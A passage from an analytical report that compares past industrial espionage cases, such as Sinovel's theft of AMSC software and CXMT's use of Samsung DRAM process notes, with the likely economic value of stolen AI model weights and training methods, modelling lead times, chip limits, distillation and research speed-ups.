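| New capacity in China | 4,386 MW | 2,939 MW | −33% |
| Share of the Chinese market | 23.2% | about 16.7% | −6.5 points |

The capacity figure for 2011 comes from *Country Focus* (2012), an industry newsletter. The 16.7% follows from the newsletter's figures for Sinovel's competitor Goldwind, which installed 3,600 MW and had 20.4% of the market.

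Sinovel blamed stronger competition, slower economic growth and tighter lending. But the same figures imply that the Chinese market shrank by only about 7%, so Sinovel mostly lost ground to its competitors. After two years of losses, it warned that the stock exchange might delist it, according to Recharge, a wind-industry news service. It made its first profit in three years in 2014, but Recharge reported that falling turbine sales hurt its results again in 2015.

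The theft may still have been profitable. The software helped turbines regulate the flow of electricity into the grid, and AMSC accused Sinovel of installing it in more than 1,000 turbines, according to BloombergQuint's *Sinovel Must Pay $59 Million as Punishment in Trade Secrets Case*. American prosecutors said Sinovel stole the technology instead of paying for more than $800 million in products and services it had agreed to buy. The Department of Justice announced that Sinovel later had to pay AMSC $57.5 million.

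The difference of more than $740 million is a poor estimate of the gain from the theft. Software was only part of what Sinovel had agreed to buy, so it still had to get the other products elsewhere, although it needed fewer of them because its sales had halved. Sinovel's refusal to pay its supplier was also a separate act from the theft, even if the theft made the refusal easier.

Sinovel's sales might have fallen even further without the stolen code. Still, the case shows that stolen technology can be useful to a company without making it successful. The theft also doesn't explain how China caught up in wind power, because Chinese manufacturers, including joint ventures with foreign firms, had already raised their share of the home market from 17% in 2004 to about 90% in 2010.

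### CXMT and Samsung's memory chips

The Chinese company ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM, the working memory in computers, has been much more successful. Its technology came from Samsung, a South Korean company, so the American data do not include this case.

Samsung had spent about 1.6 trillion won (roughly $1.1 billion) developing the manufacturing process, according to the technology newspaper Digitimes. IBTimes UK's *Samsung Execs Charged in Massive 10nm DRAM Trillion-Won Leak to China* reports that a former Samsung employee allegedly gave CXMT hundreds of pages of notes when he joined the company in 2016. CXMT's engineers tested and adapted the technology, and in 2023 CXMT became the fourth company in the world to mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM.

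The evidence that CXMT used the material is unusually direct. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* reports that a South Korean court described a written plan, "Project Hefei", and a stolen recipe with 620 steps. 채 (2026) reports in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* that in September 2026 a former Samsung manager who was appealing against a long sentence admitted that CXMT's process was Samsung's. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology to skip years* (2026) reports that an engineer who had spent almost three decades at Samsung testified that the leaks saved CXMT years of research.

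Tom's Hardware now puts CXMT's share of the world DRAM market at 10%, up from zero when the company started. Analysts quoted by TechSpot think it could reach 15%, depending on how much capacity it uses and how many of its chips work. Reuters' *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* (2025) reports that South Korean authorities believe the leaks helped China develop high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need.

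Not all of the 10% is a return on theft. Korean prosecutors say a Chinese local government invested 2.6 trillion won in CXMT, more than Samsung had spent on developing the process. CXMT also hired experienced Samsung staff, who could explain the documents and solve problems that the documents didn't cover. In this respect, CXMT was more like the Chinese steel plants that received Soviet training than those that received only equipment.

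The gain also depends on when CXMT would have entered the market without the theft. Suppose its market share grows by 2 percentage points a year until it reaches 15%, and the theft let it start three years earlier. From the third year until growth stops, its share is 6 points higher than it would have been without the theft. The difference then shrinks to zero over the next three years, because CXMT would have reached 15% anyway. If the company could never have entered the market without Samsung's process, the whole 15% would be a lasting gain.

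Single cases can show that stolen technology reached a product, how long this took and what else the company needed, but they don't show the average gain. CXMT attracts attention because it succeeded, while a start-up that failed after two years of trying to use a stolen design would probably have closed unnoticed. These cases also don't show how much the Chinese state directed the thefts. The American jury convicted Sinovel of wire fraud and stealing trade secrets, not of economic espionage for a foreign government.

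### Did the thefts bring quick but short-lived gains?

Commentators disagree about how much China owes to espionage. The National Interest's *The Cold War Sideshow Includes Economic Espionage with Chinese Characteristics* claims that China's rise in information technology would have been impossible without espionage, because latecomers need so much time and money to build know-how. A Lawyers, Guns and Money blog post points out that scholars have struggled to demonstrate much effect from industrial espionage in general, and that less advanced economies often have trouble using what they steal.

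There is little evidence for either part of the common middle position, which holds that Chinese cyber-espionage helped the country's industries catch up quickly but brought them little lasting gain.

It is unclear whether hacking was the main means of theft. Sinovel recruited an AMSC employee, and CXMT hired people from Samsung. A later ITIF report on Chinese espionage (2025) describes subsidiaries and consulting fronts that recruit American talent and pass their know-how to Chinese state-owned enterprises. Kao and Tadepalli's export estimates combine hacks with thefts by insiders, so they can't show whether hacking alone helped.

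The gains do not seem to have come quickly. Chinese exports of the targeted products fell in the first years after a theft. CXMT took about seven years to go from the first notes to mass production of 18-nanometre chips, even with former Samsung employees and heavy public funding.

The claim that the gains did not last has the least support. Chinese exports recovered in the later years, whereas a fading gain would appear as an early rise followed by a decline. Because the placebo test failed, though, neither the earlier decline in exports nor the recovery is strong evidence. CXMT is still expanding a decade after the first leak. The best evidence of fading comes from East Germany, a small, isolated economy with much less ability than China to develop what it stole.

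No other study seems to have estimated what Chinese companies or industries gained. The closest is by the political scientist William Akoto, summarised in American University's *Who spies on whom?* (2024). Akoto finds that state-sponsored economic cyber-espionage is more common between countries whose products are similarly complex, and argues that such countries can make better use of each other's secrets. This fits the East German results by sector. It would also suggest that China can use more of what it steals as it becomes more advanced. But Akoto studies whom states choose to spy on, and similar countries may instead spy on each other because they compete for the same customers.

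It seems more likely that a few Chinese industries gained substantially from the thefts, mostly within China's home market, than that none gained at all. CXMT alone makes it hard to believe that the thefts were worthless. It is unknown whether they noticeably raised the productivity of Chinese industry as a whole, and a 40% fall in American exports is not evidence enough to settle this.

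## Whether the estimates apply to stolen AI model weights

None of the espionage studies covers the theft of AI model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the working model. Their estimates are therefore useful here only where the reason behind a result also applies to weights. CXMT needed about seven years to get from Samsung's notes to mass-produced memory chips, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights may be able to use the model within days or weeks.

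### A finished product

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of research, but copying the finished model costs almost nothing. Anyone with the weights, a description of the model's architecture and enough suitable chips can run the same model. They don't need to work out how to make it, whereas the engineers at Carl Zeiss Jena had a stolen sample of the 1-megabit chip and still had to work out how to make another one.

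A stolen copy of a model may not be worth what the original cost to develop. Even that cost is easy to get wrong, as Allen explained in *Written Testimony* to the science committee of the US House of Representatives. A widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek covered only the final training run, at $2 per chip-hour. It left out the later fine-tuning, the cost of running the model and hundreds of earlier experiments, which a thief benefits from without paying for them.

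Someone who steals a model's weights saves only what it would have cost to get a similar model another way, which can be much less than the original developer spent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, roughly estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as high (148.2 against 150.0 on Epoch's index) with less than a tenth as much computation. Stealing GPT-5 on its release day would therefore have saved the thief about half a year and the cost of developing a model like Kimi K2.5.

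### What the thief still needs

Weights do not include the software that serves a model to many users at once. This software spreads the model over many chips and groups requests to keep the chips busy. Free versions exist, but the thief may have to adapt them to an unfamiliar model design and to different chips. If the adaptation is poor, the model still works, but each answer costs more.

Adaptation can be quick. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, a newsletter article, describes eight Chinese chipmakers that adapted their chips to a new Chinese model on the day it came out. They had probably prepared with the developer's help, which someone who stole an American model would not have. It seems reasonable to guess that adaptation would take weeks or a few months for a stolen model, compared with the three years that Glitz and Meyersson allowed for the Stasi's documents.

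The thief also lacks the training methods, so its engineers can run the model and train it further for particular tasks, but they can't make the next model. The Chinese steel plants that received Soviet equipment without training for their staff were in a similar position. They did well until the equipment became obsolete, which happens much faster to AI models than to blast furnaces.

Finally, the thief needs chips, and unlike software and methods, it cannot copy or relearn those.

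### How quickly the economy could use a stolen model

In the past, stolen technology raised productivity slowly, mainly because factories had to rebuild their production around it. Starting up a stolen AI model requires little such rebuilding, but companies still have to change how they work to become more productive with it. They have to decide which tasks to give the model, connect it to their data and check its work.

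This can be hard even with the best models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest on Epoch's general index.

Many Chinese companies already use Chinese models, so they have made most of the changes that using a stolen model would require. For them, switching to one might be little harder than changing suppliers. The long delay between theft and benefit is therefore the historical finding least likely to apply to stolen weights.

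### Countries near the frontier and far behind it

In East Germany, the sectors technologically closest to the West gained the most from each stolen item, probably because their engineers were better able to use it. Running a stolen AI model takes much less skill than making a chip from stolen drawings, so a country with no AI industry could gain about as much from each of the model's answers as China could.

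A country with no good models of its own does not gain more from the theft for that reason, because it can already download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. The stolen model is an improvement only over the best open-weight model, which is the same for every country.

Skill still matters for building on a stolen model. A laboratory that trains its own models can train the stolen one further, use its answers as training material or study its behaviour for clues about how the developers made it. A ministry in a country without such a laboratory can do little except run the model. The East German pattern probably applies to these further uses, which would give China an advantage over most other potential thieves.

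### A worked example of depreciation

The gains from the Stasi's thefts seem to have halved in about two and a half years. They faded because technology elsewhere kept improving, and this reason applies even more strongly to stolen model weights.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests of AI models into one scale. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose a thief steals a model that scores 170 when the best alternative available to the thief scores 163. If the alternatives also improve by 14 points a year, they will match the stolen model in six months.

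| Months after the theft | Stolen model | Best alternative | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 163 | 7 |
| 3 | 170 | 166.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 170 | 170 | 0 |

The theft saves half a year. In general, if the lead is L points and the alternatives improve by g points a year, the lead lasts L / g years. Its average size over that time is L / 2, so the total benefit, in points multiplied by years, is

L / g × L / 2 = L² / (2g)

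In the example this is 49 / 28 = 1.75. A lead of 14 points would last twice as long and be twice as large on average, so the total would be four times as large, or 7. A thief therefore gains much more from one model that is far ahead than from several that are slightly ahead.

The formula treats every point as equally valuable, which is surely wrong. Seven points may make no difference to translating an email but determine whether a model can finish a week-long programming job. The formula also assumes the thief's own laboratories keep working as hard as before. If they relax because they have a stolen model, the alternatives improve more slowly and the stolen model seems to keep its value longer, although the country is worse off. The fall in East German patenting suggests this is a risk.

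### The gap at the end of 2026

The best open-weight models are a reasonable proxy for what a thief could use without stealing, especially for China, because Chinese companies make most of the leading ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models were on average three months and 7 points behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret. From January to May 2026, the average gap was four months and 8 points.

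These figures do not fit the trend of 14 points a year, at which 8 points would take almost seven months. This is probably because the best models were improving faster than that at the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 in November 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, a rate of about 20 points a year.

For Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, the two methods agree. It scored 157.3, and the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. At 14 points a year, the 5.2-point difference corresponds to 4.4 months. The first closed model to pass Kimi K3's score, GPT-5.4 Pro, came out 4.4 months before Kimi K3.

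The most recent comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The best open-weight model on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Time at 14 points a year | Time since closed models reached that level |
|---|---|---|---|
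| October 2025 | 7 | 6 months | 3 months |
| January to May 2026 | 8 | 7 months | 4 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.2 | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 31 (other scale) | – | 3 months |

The last column measures the past, but a thief's saving depends on how long the alternatives will take to reach the stolen model's level. Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best closed models had gained at most 45 points in the previous five months or so, about 9 a month. If open-weight models improve at that speed, they will match Fable 5.2 in about three and a half months, and someone who stole it on 3 December would lose the advantage around mid-March 2027.

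Epoch's index also suggests a figure below half a year. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is 11.5 points more than Fable 5 scored in June. That pace is almost twice the long-run rate, and at that speed a 7-point lead lasts three months.

The saving could be larger if the thief took a model the company had not yet released. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a given score privately before doing so publicly. If the stolen model is two months ahead of anything on the market, the saving rises from three and a half months to five and a half, and the formula gives a total benefit about two and a half times as high. The thief's country may also have better unreleased models, which would reduce the saving.

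A state may also care more about some abilities, such as cybersecurity, than others. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity than on the general index, so stolen weights would keep their value longer for an intelligence agency than for an ordinary company.

### Distillation as a cheaper alternative

Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, partly because their developers can learn from closed models without stealing them. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company reports and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) and found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods.

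Distillation lowers the value of stolen weights, because a laboratory that can get most of a model's abilities by training on its answers gains less from having the model itself. But American companies are getting better at preventing distillation. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed these safeguards for part of the delay to GLM-5.5, the next flagship model of the Chinese company Z.AI, which had planned to release it in November.

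If the safeguards hold, Chinese models will fall further behind, and stolen weights will become more valuable. The stolen model will keep its lead longer, and the thief can generate as many answers for distillation as its chips allow, without an American company cutting off its access.

### What the victim would lose

If Kao and Tadepalli are right that stolen secrets lose their value sooner in fast-moving industries, AI companies should lose relatively little from theft. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 at the beginning of September and Fable 5.2 by early November, so a copy of Fable 5 stolen at release would have been two versions behind within about five months.

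Customers also have cheap substitutes. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that open-weight models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Many of the customers most willing to accept a slightly worse model for less money have presumably already switched.

The remaining customers pay to use a model that is a few months ahead of the others, and theft removes that lead, so the loss may be large for a short time. If a theft cost a company with $65 billion in yearly revenue 10% of its sales for three months, the company would lose about $1.6 billion, or 2.5% of a year's revenue. That is far less than the 40% loss within five years that Kao and Tadepalli estimate for the victims they studied.

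The 10% is only an illustration, and the true figure would depend on what the thief did with the model. If a state kept the model for its own agencies, the victim might lose almost nothing, as happened with the West German firms the Stasi spied on. A company that sold access cheaply in Asia and Europe would compete directly with the victim, although a shortage of chips would limit how many customers it could serve. If the thief published the weights, anyone with chips could run the model. The victim would then probably lose the most, and the gain would go mainly to users around the world rather than to the thief.

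Kao and Tadepalli's result for fast-moving industries is also a weak basis for optimism, because their sample is small and includes no company whose entire business depends on a few files. If lost revenue forces an AI company to train its next model with fewer chips, the damage will continue after the stolen model is no longer competitive.

### How chips limit the benefit

A country's total benefit from a stolen model is roughly the benefit per task multiplied by the number of tasks its chips can handle. Making a thousand copies of the weights does not help if the country has only enough chips to run ten.

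Large models need many chips just to fit in memory. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up 3,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip, which the United States approved for sale to China in December 2025, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so running one copy of a model that size would take at least 22 of them. American companies generally do not publish the size of their best models.

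Few suitable chips are likely to be idle. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that worldwide demand for running models seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them. A stolen model would therefore mostly have to replace a Chinese model on chips already in use, and whether the switch is worthwhile depends on the task.

Suppose a company's chips can handle 100 million tasks a day with its own model, each worth 10 cents, for a total of $10 million. The stolen model needs twice as much computation per task. It does no better on 90% of tasks, but on the hardest 10% its work is worth 60 cents per task. If the company switches completely, it can handle only 50 million tasks, worth an average of 15 cents each, and the total falls to $7.5 million. If it uses the stolen model only for the 10 million hard tasks, those are worth $6 million. The remaining chips can handle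 80 million easy tasks with the company's own model, worth $8 million, so the total rises to $14 million.

Even a company with few chips can gain from a better model, but the gain comes from a limited set of difficult jobs. With half as many chips, it would still use the stolen model for most of those jobs and give up easy tasks instead, so the shortage would hurt its ordinary business more than its use of the stolen model. A chip shortage therefore limits a state less if it wants the weights mainly for a few valuable purposes, such as weapons design or AI research, than if it wants to raise the productivity of its whole economy.

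China has far fewer chips than the United States. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have about three times the processing power of Huawei's best, according to Eye on China. The difference in how fast they run models may be larger or smaller, because speed also depends on memory, software, and the connections between chips.

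Chinese companies have partly made up for this by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which the 10% does not include. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for supplying them with large amounts of this computing power. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses this access completely, according to The Business Times. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports delays at DeepSeek too.

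Most of this evidence comes from unnamed sources, and companies that want looser rules have a reason to complain. But there are other signs that the rule has had an effect. Data centres in Asia have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of one Nvidia chip, the B300, fell by 7% in less than a month.

### Why chip controls can also make weights more valuable

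Chip restrictions reduce what a thief can do with a stolen model, but they also make it harder to develop an alternative. If Moonshot's releases came half as often and each brought the same improvement, its models would gain 7 points a year instead of 14. A stolen model with a 7-point lead would then stay ahead for a year instead of six months, and the benefit per chip would double. If the restrictions also halved the number of chips available for running models, the total benefit would stay the same.

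Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the delay could reach nine months. If the gap grew from four months to nine while models kept improving at the same rate, both the size and the duration of the lead would more than double, so the benefit per chip would be about five times as high.

Training is also harder than running a model, because thousands of chips have to work together closely for weeks or months. Eye on China reports that the new Chinese model ran entirely on Chinese chips, while its developer seems to have used a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips to train it. Stealing weights lets a thief skip training, where its own chips are the greatest handicap. On balance, chip controls probably reduce the value of stolen weights to the wider Chinese economy, where the number of tasks matters most. But the controls may increase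 the weights' value to a laboratory or agency that needs only a few thousand chips.

### Stolen models that do AI research

A stolen model used only as a product helps its users until something better replaces it. If it can also do AI research, it may help the thief develop the replacement, and part of the gain could last. A model that can design experiments and explain their results might give a laboratory some of the lasting know-how that Soviet trainers gave the Chinese steel plants.

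There is evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or by about 29 points a year instead of 15 on an internal index, according to the Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). METR guessed that AI now accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, concludes that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72).

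Suppose the earlier laboratory, which is 7 points behind and improves by 14 points a year, steals the model. Without the theft, it would reach the model's level in six months. If the stolen model makes its research 1.7 times as fast, it gets there in three and a half months. Its own models can then provide the same help, and it is permanently two and a half months ahead of where it would have been without the theft.

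If the speed-up is s, the head start is (L / g) × (1 − 1/s) years, and the laboratory stays L × (s − 1) points ahead of where it would otherwise have been. METR estimates Anthropic's overall acceleration at 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumptions. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed in each case, the speed-up from AI is about 1.08 to 2.5.

| Speed-up from the stolen model | Time to match it | Lasting head start | Lasting lead |
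|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months | 0 | 0 |
| 1.08 | 5.6 months | 0.4 months | 0.6 points |
| 1.7 | 3.5 months | 2.5 months | 4.9 points |
| 2.5 | 2.4 months | 3.6 months | 10.5 points |

These figures are too high if the laboratory already has AI that speeds up its research, as it probably does. If its own model makes its work 1.4 times as fast and the stolen one would make it 1.7 times as fast, the theft speeds up the work by a factor of only 1.2, and the head start is about one month. But the calculation assumes that the speed-up stays constant. If better models speed up research even more, a one-month head start could become a large lead. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

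Lifland and colleagues all think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also think China would probably be able to steal the training methods for such a model, and maybe the weights. A thief with the weights could run as many copies of an expert researcher as it had chips for, and estimates from steel plants or paint companies would be of little use in valuing those copies.

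If, as Hong's results indicate, the best models do not meet the standard for an employee at a small research organisation, they may be further from replacing AI researchers than their scores suggest. Most of the tests in the index that METR used have clear goals and results that a computer can check, while research also involves choosing the right question and noticing when a result makes no sense. But a model can greatly speed up a team without being able to replace any of its members, so Hong's findings count more against the 2027 forecast than against the current speed-up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

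It is also uncertain how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR acknowledges that the 80% figure is a guess. It concluded that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence for this. The AI Futures Project's model had not predicted the speed-up. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026.

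For stolen weights, the most important assumption is that a thief would get the same speed-up as Anthropic. AI research requires experiments, which require chips. Suppose a laboratory moves a fifth of its chips from experiments to running the stolen model. If the model makes the remaining experiments 1.7 times as productive, research goes 36% faster (0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36). If it makes them only 1.3 times as productive, the gain is 4%. Anthropic's researchers have also built their tools and working habits around their own models, and a thief would have to develop these from scratch.

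Forecasters disagree widely on when automated researchers will arrive. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) collects reactions to METR's report. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and many others are sceptical. If automated researchers are still several years away, a model stolen in December 2026 will be obsolete long before they arrive, and most of its value will come from the few months when it is better than the alternatives. If they arrive in 2027, the weights most worth stealing do not exist yet.

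## Whether the estimates apply to stolen AI training methods

Stolen training methods are useful only once the thief has trained a model with them, but they can be reused for every later model, while stolen weights provide just one model, which is obsolete within months. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that some methods are therefore worth more than any single model. Methods are also more similar than weights to what the Stasi collected, so more of the historical evidence may apply to them.

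### What counts as a method

Model design is the structure of the network, such as the transformer used in today's language models. Data preparation covers how a laboratory collects, filters and generates training text. A training recipe is the order and settings of the training steps, including later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of attempting tasks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include techniques for running a finished model cheaply, but exclude weights and raw datasets.

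Knowing which experiments failed can be as useful as knowing which succeeded. AI laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Suppose a laboratory uses 70% of its computing power for experiments and 30% for the final training run. If a list of a competitor's failed experiments lets it skip half of its own, it can use 65% for the final run, about 2.2 times as much as before.

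### What fits in a document

Some AI training methods fill tens of thousands of lines of code, but many are very short. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says that a secret may be only a few sentences long, and that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads from one employer to the next.

Some of the skill is harder to write down. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, lists the main difficulties in reinforcement learning. Engineers have to build varied practice tasks that the model cannot pass by cheating, cope with errors in automatic grading, and keep training stable when the model learns from an older version's answers. The researcher thinks a laboratory has to develop these abilities itself.

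The tacit part is probably still smaller than it was in the Chinese steel plants. An engineer can test a stolen instruction on a small model within days, without foreign machinery or materials. A thief can also recruit someone who has done the work, as CXMT did with Samsung's engineers.

Toner reports that an intruder took information about OpenAI's methods in 2023. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding of stealing confidential information from Google, much of it about AI chips. Nobody seems to have estimated what any recipient gained from either theft.

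### How much time a stolen method saves

Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates are usually too high. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because finding better methods takes experiments, which need chips. Someone who steals a method gets the results of those experiments without needing the chips to run them.

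Economists can express the value of a method as computation saved, using algorithmic efficiency, which is how much computation a given level of AI capability requires. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast it improves with the equation

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability score, F is the computation used to train it and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

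If a stolen method cuts computation by a factor of c, and the thief's own methods improve by a factor of g each year, the thief would have needed t years to reach the same saving alone, where g^t = c. So

t = ln(c) / ln(g)

With sixfold yearly progress, a threefold saving is equivalent to 1.10 / 1.79 = 0.61 years of progress, or about seven months. The list of failed experiments, which made the final run 2.2 times as large, would be equivalent to about five months.

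The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates run from 1 to 50, mainly because k differs between families of models. An estimate of 1 means that methods do not improve, and the formula then gives an infinite saving. When they track the models with the best methods instead of the highest scores, their central estimate is 9. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a figure of about 3 from an earlier study.

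Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. These estimates cover only the first stage of training.

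At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the computation needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the result depends on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which needed unusually large amounts of computation for their capabilities, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison.

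The table shows the months saved, assuming the thief's supply of computing power stays the same.

| Thief's yearly improvement | Source of the figure | 1.5-fold saving | Threefold saving | Tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han | 8 | 21 | 43 |
| 3-fold | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | 4 | 12 | 25 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, best methods | 2 | 6 | 13 |
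| 60-fold | MIRI, highest estimate | 1 | 3 | 7 |

### Why a slower thief saves more time

The stolen method is equally good in every column of the table. A slower laboratory saves more time only because it would have taken longer to find an equal improvement itself. The time saved therefore depends on the thief's own rate of progress, but most published estimates describe the leading laboratories or the field as a whole.

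Stolen methods save less time when the thief's supply of chips is growing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training computation for leading models grows about fivefold a year. If a thief's computation grows that fast while its methods improve sixfold a year, the combined improvement is thirtyfold a year, and a threefold reduction in the computation needed saves ln(3) / ln(30) = 0.32 years, or about four months. Ho and colleagues' capability scores give nearly the same answer. The same reduction adds 0.168 × ln(3) = 0.18 points, which is 0.34 years of progress at the 0.55 points a year the best models were gaining.

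If chip controls stopped the thief's chip supply from growing, the stolen method would thus save seven months instead of four, but the controls would still leave the thief worse off overall. Likewise, a slow laboratory that saves a year by stealing a method may still be two years behind.

### How fast methods spread without theft

The formula assumes the thief would otherwise find an equal improvement on its own, but often it could wait. Epoch AI gives two examples. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, sometimes with several times less computation.

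Ideas spread as researchers read papers, talk to each other and change jobs. Knowing that an idea has worked elsewhere also helps, because a laboratory will then put far more effort into it.

If a laboratory steals a method that it would have learned legally four months later, it gains four months of use. Any lasting advantage has to come from what it discovers with the method in that time. The victim also loses less, because its lead would soon have shrunk anyway.

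Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The gap is an imperfect measure of how fast methods spread, since it also reflects chips, distillation and perhaps theft. But a gap this short makes it unlikely that American laboratories had many indispensable methods that stayed secret for years.

Methods that leave no trace in a model's behaviour should spread more slowly, which makes them more worth stealing. Anthropic evidently thinks it has information worth protecting. The company removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

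### Do a few methods carry most of the value?

In East Germany, about one stolen item in a hundred seems to have produced most of the benefit. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, find that the gains from AI methods are similarly concentrated. They reconstruct a 3,360-fold improvement in efficiency up to 2023. Replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and amount of data accounts for a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

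Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's advantage on models with fewer than 30 million parameters and extrapolated it to much larger ones. They calculated the gain from a better balance between model size and training data rather than measuring it. The two most valuable ideas were published, so a spy could have gained only by getting them early.

Patel and Han's results, by contrast, suggest there may be no single secret that is worth most of the total. Their comparison starts in 2019, after the transformer had appeared, and most of the later gain comes from improving the data, which includes collecting more web pages, extracting text more cleanly and filtering it more carefully. But they used millions of times less computation than a leading model needs. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, and that many design changes were valuable mainly because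 they made large training runs possible.

Stealing many methods may also bring less than their separate effects suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested individually, efficiency improved 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7-fold. If a thief already has good methods, their gains will probably overlap with those from the stolen ones in a similar way.

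The concentration of value probably applies to rare changes such as the transformer, but less clearly to the everyday improvements that most of a laboratory's documents describe.

### Do laboratories near the frontier gain most?

East German industries closest to the West gained most from each stolen item. The best reason to expect the same pattern in AI is that some methods work better at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the computation available in 2017, they estimated that the transformer needed 77 times less.

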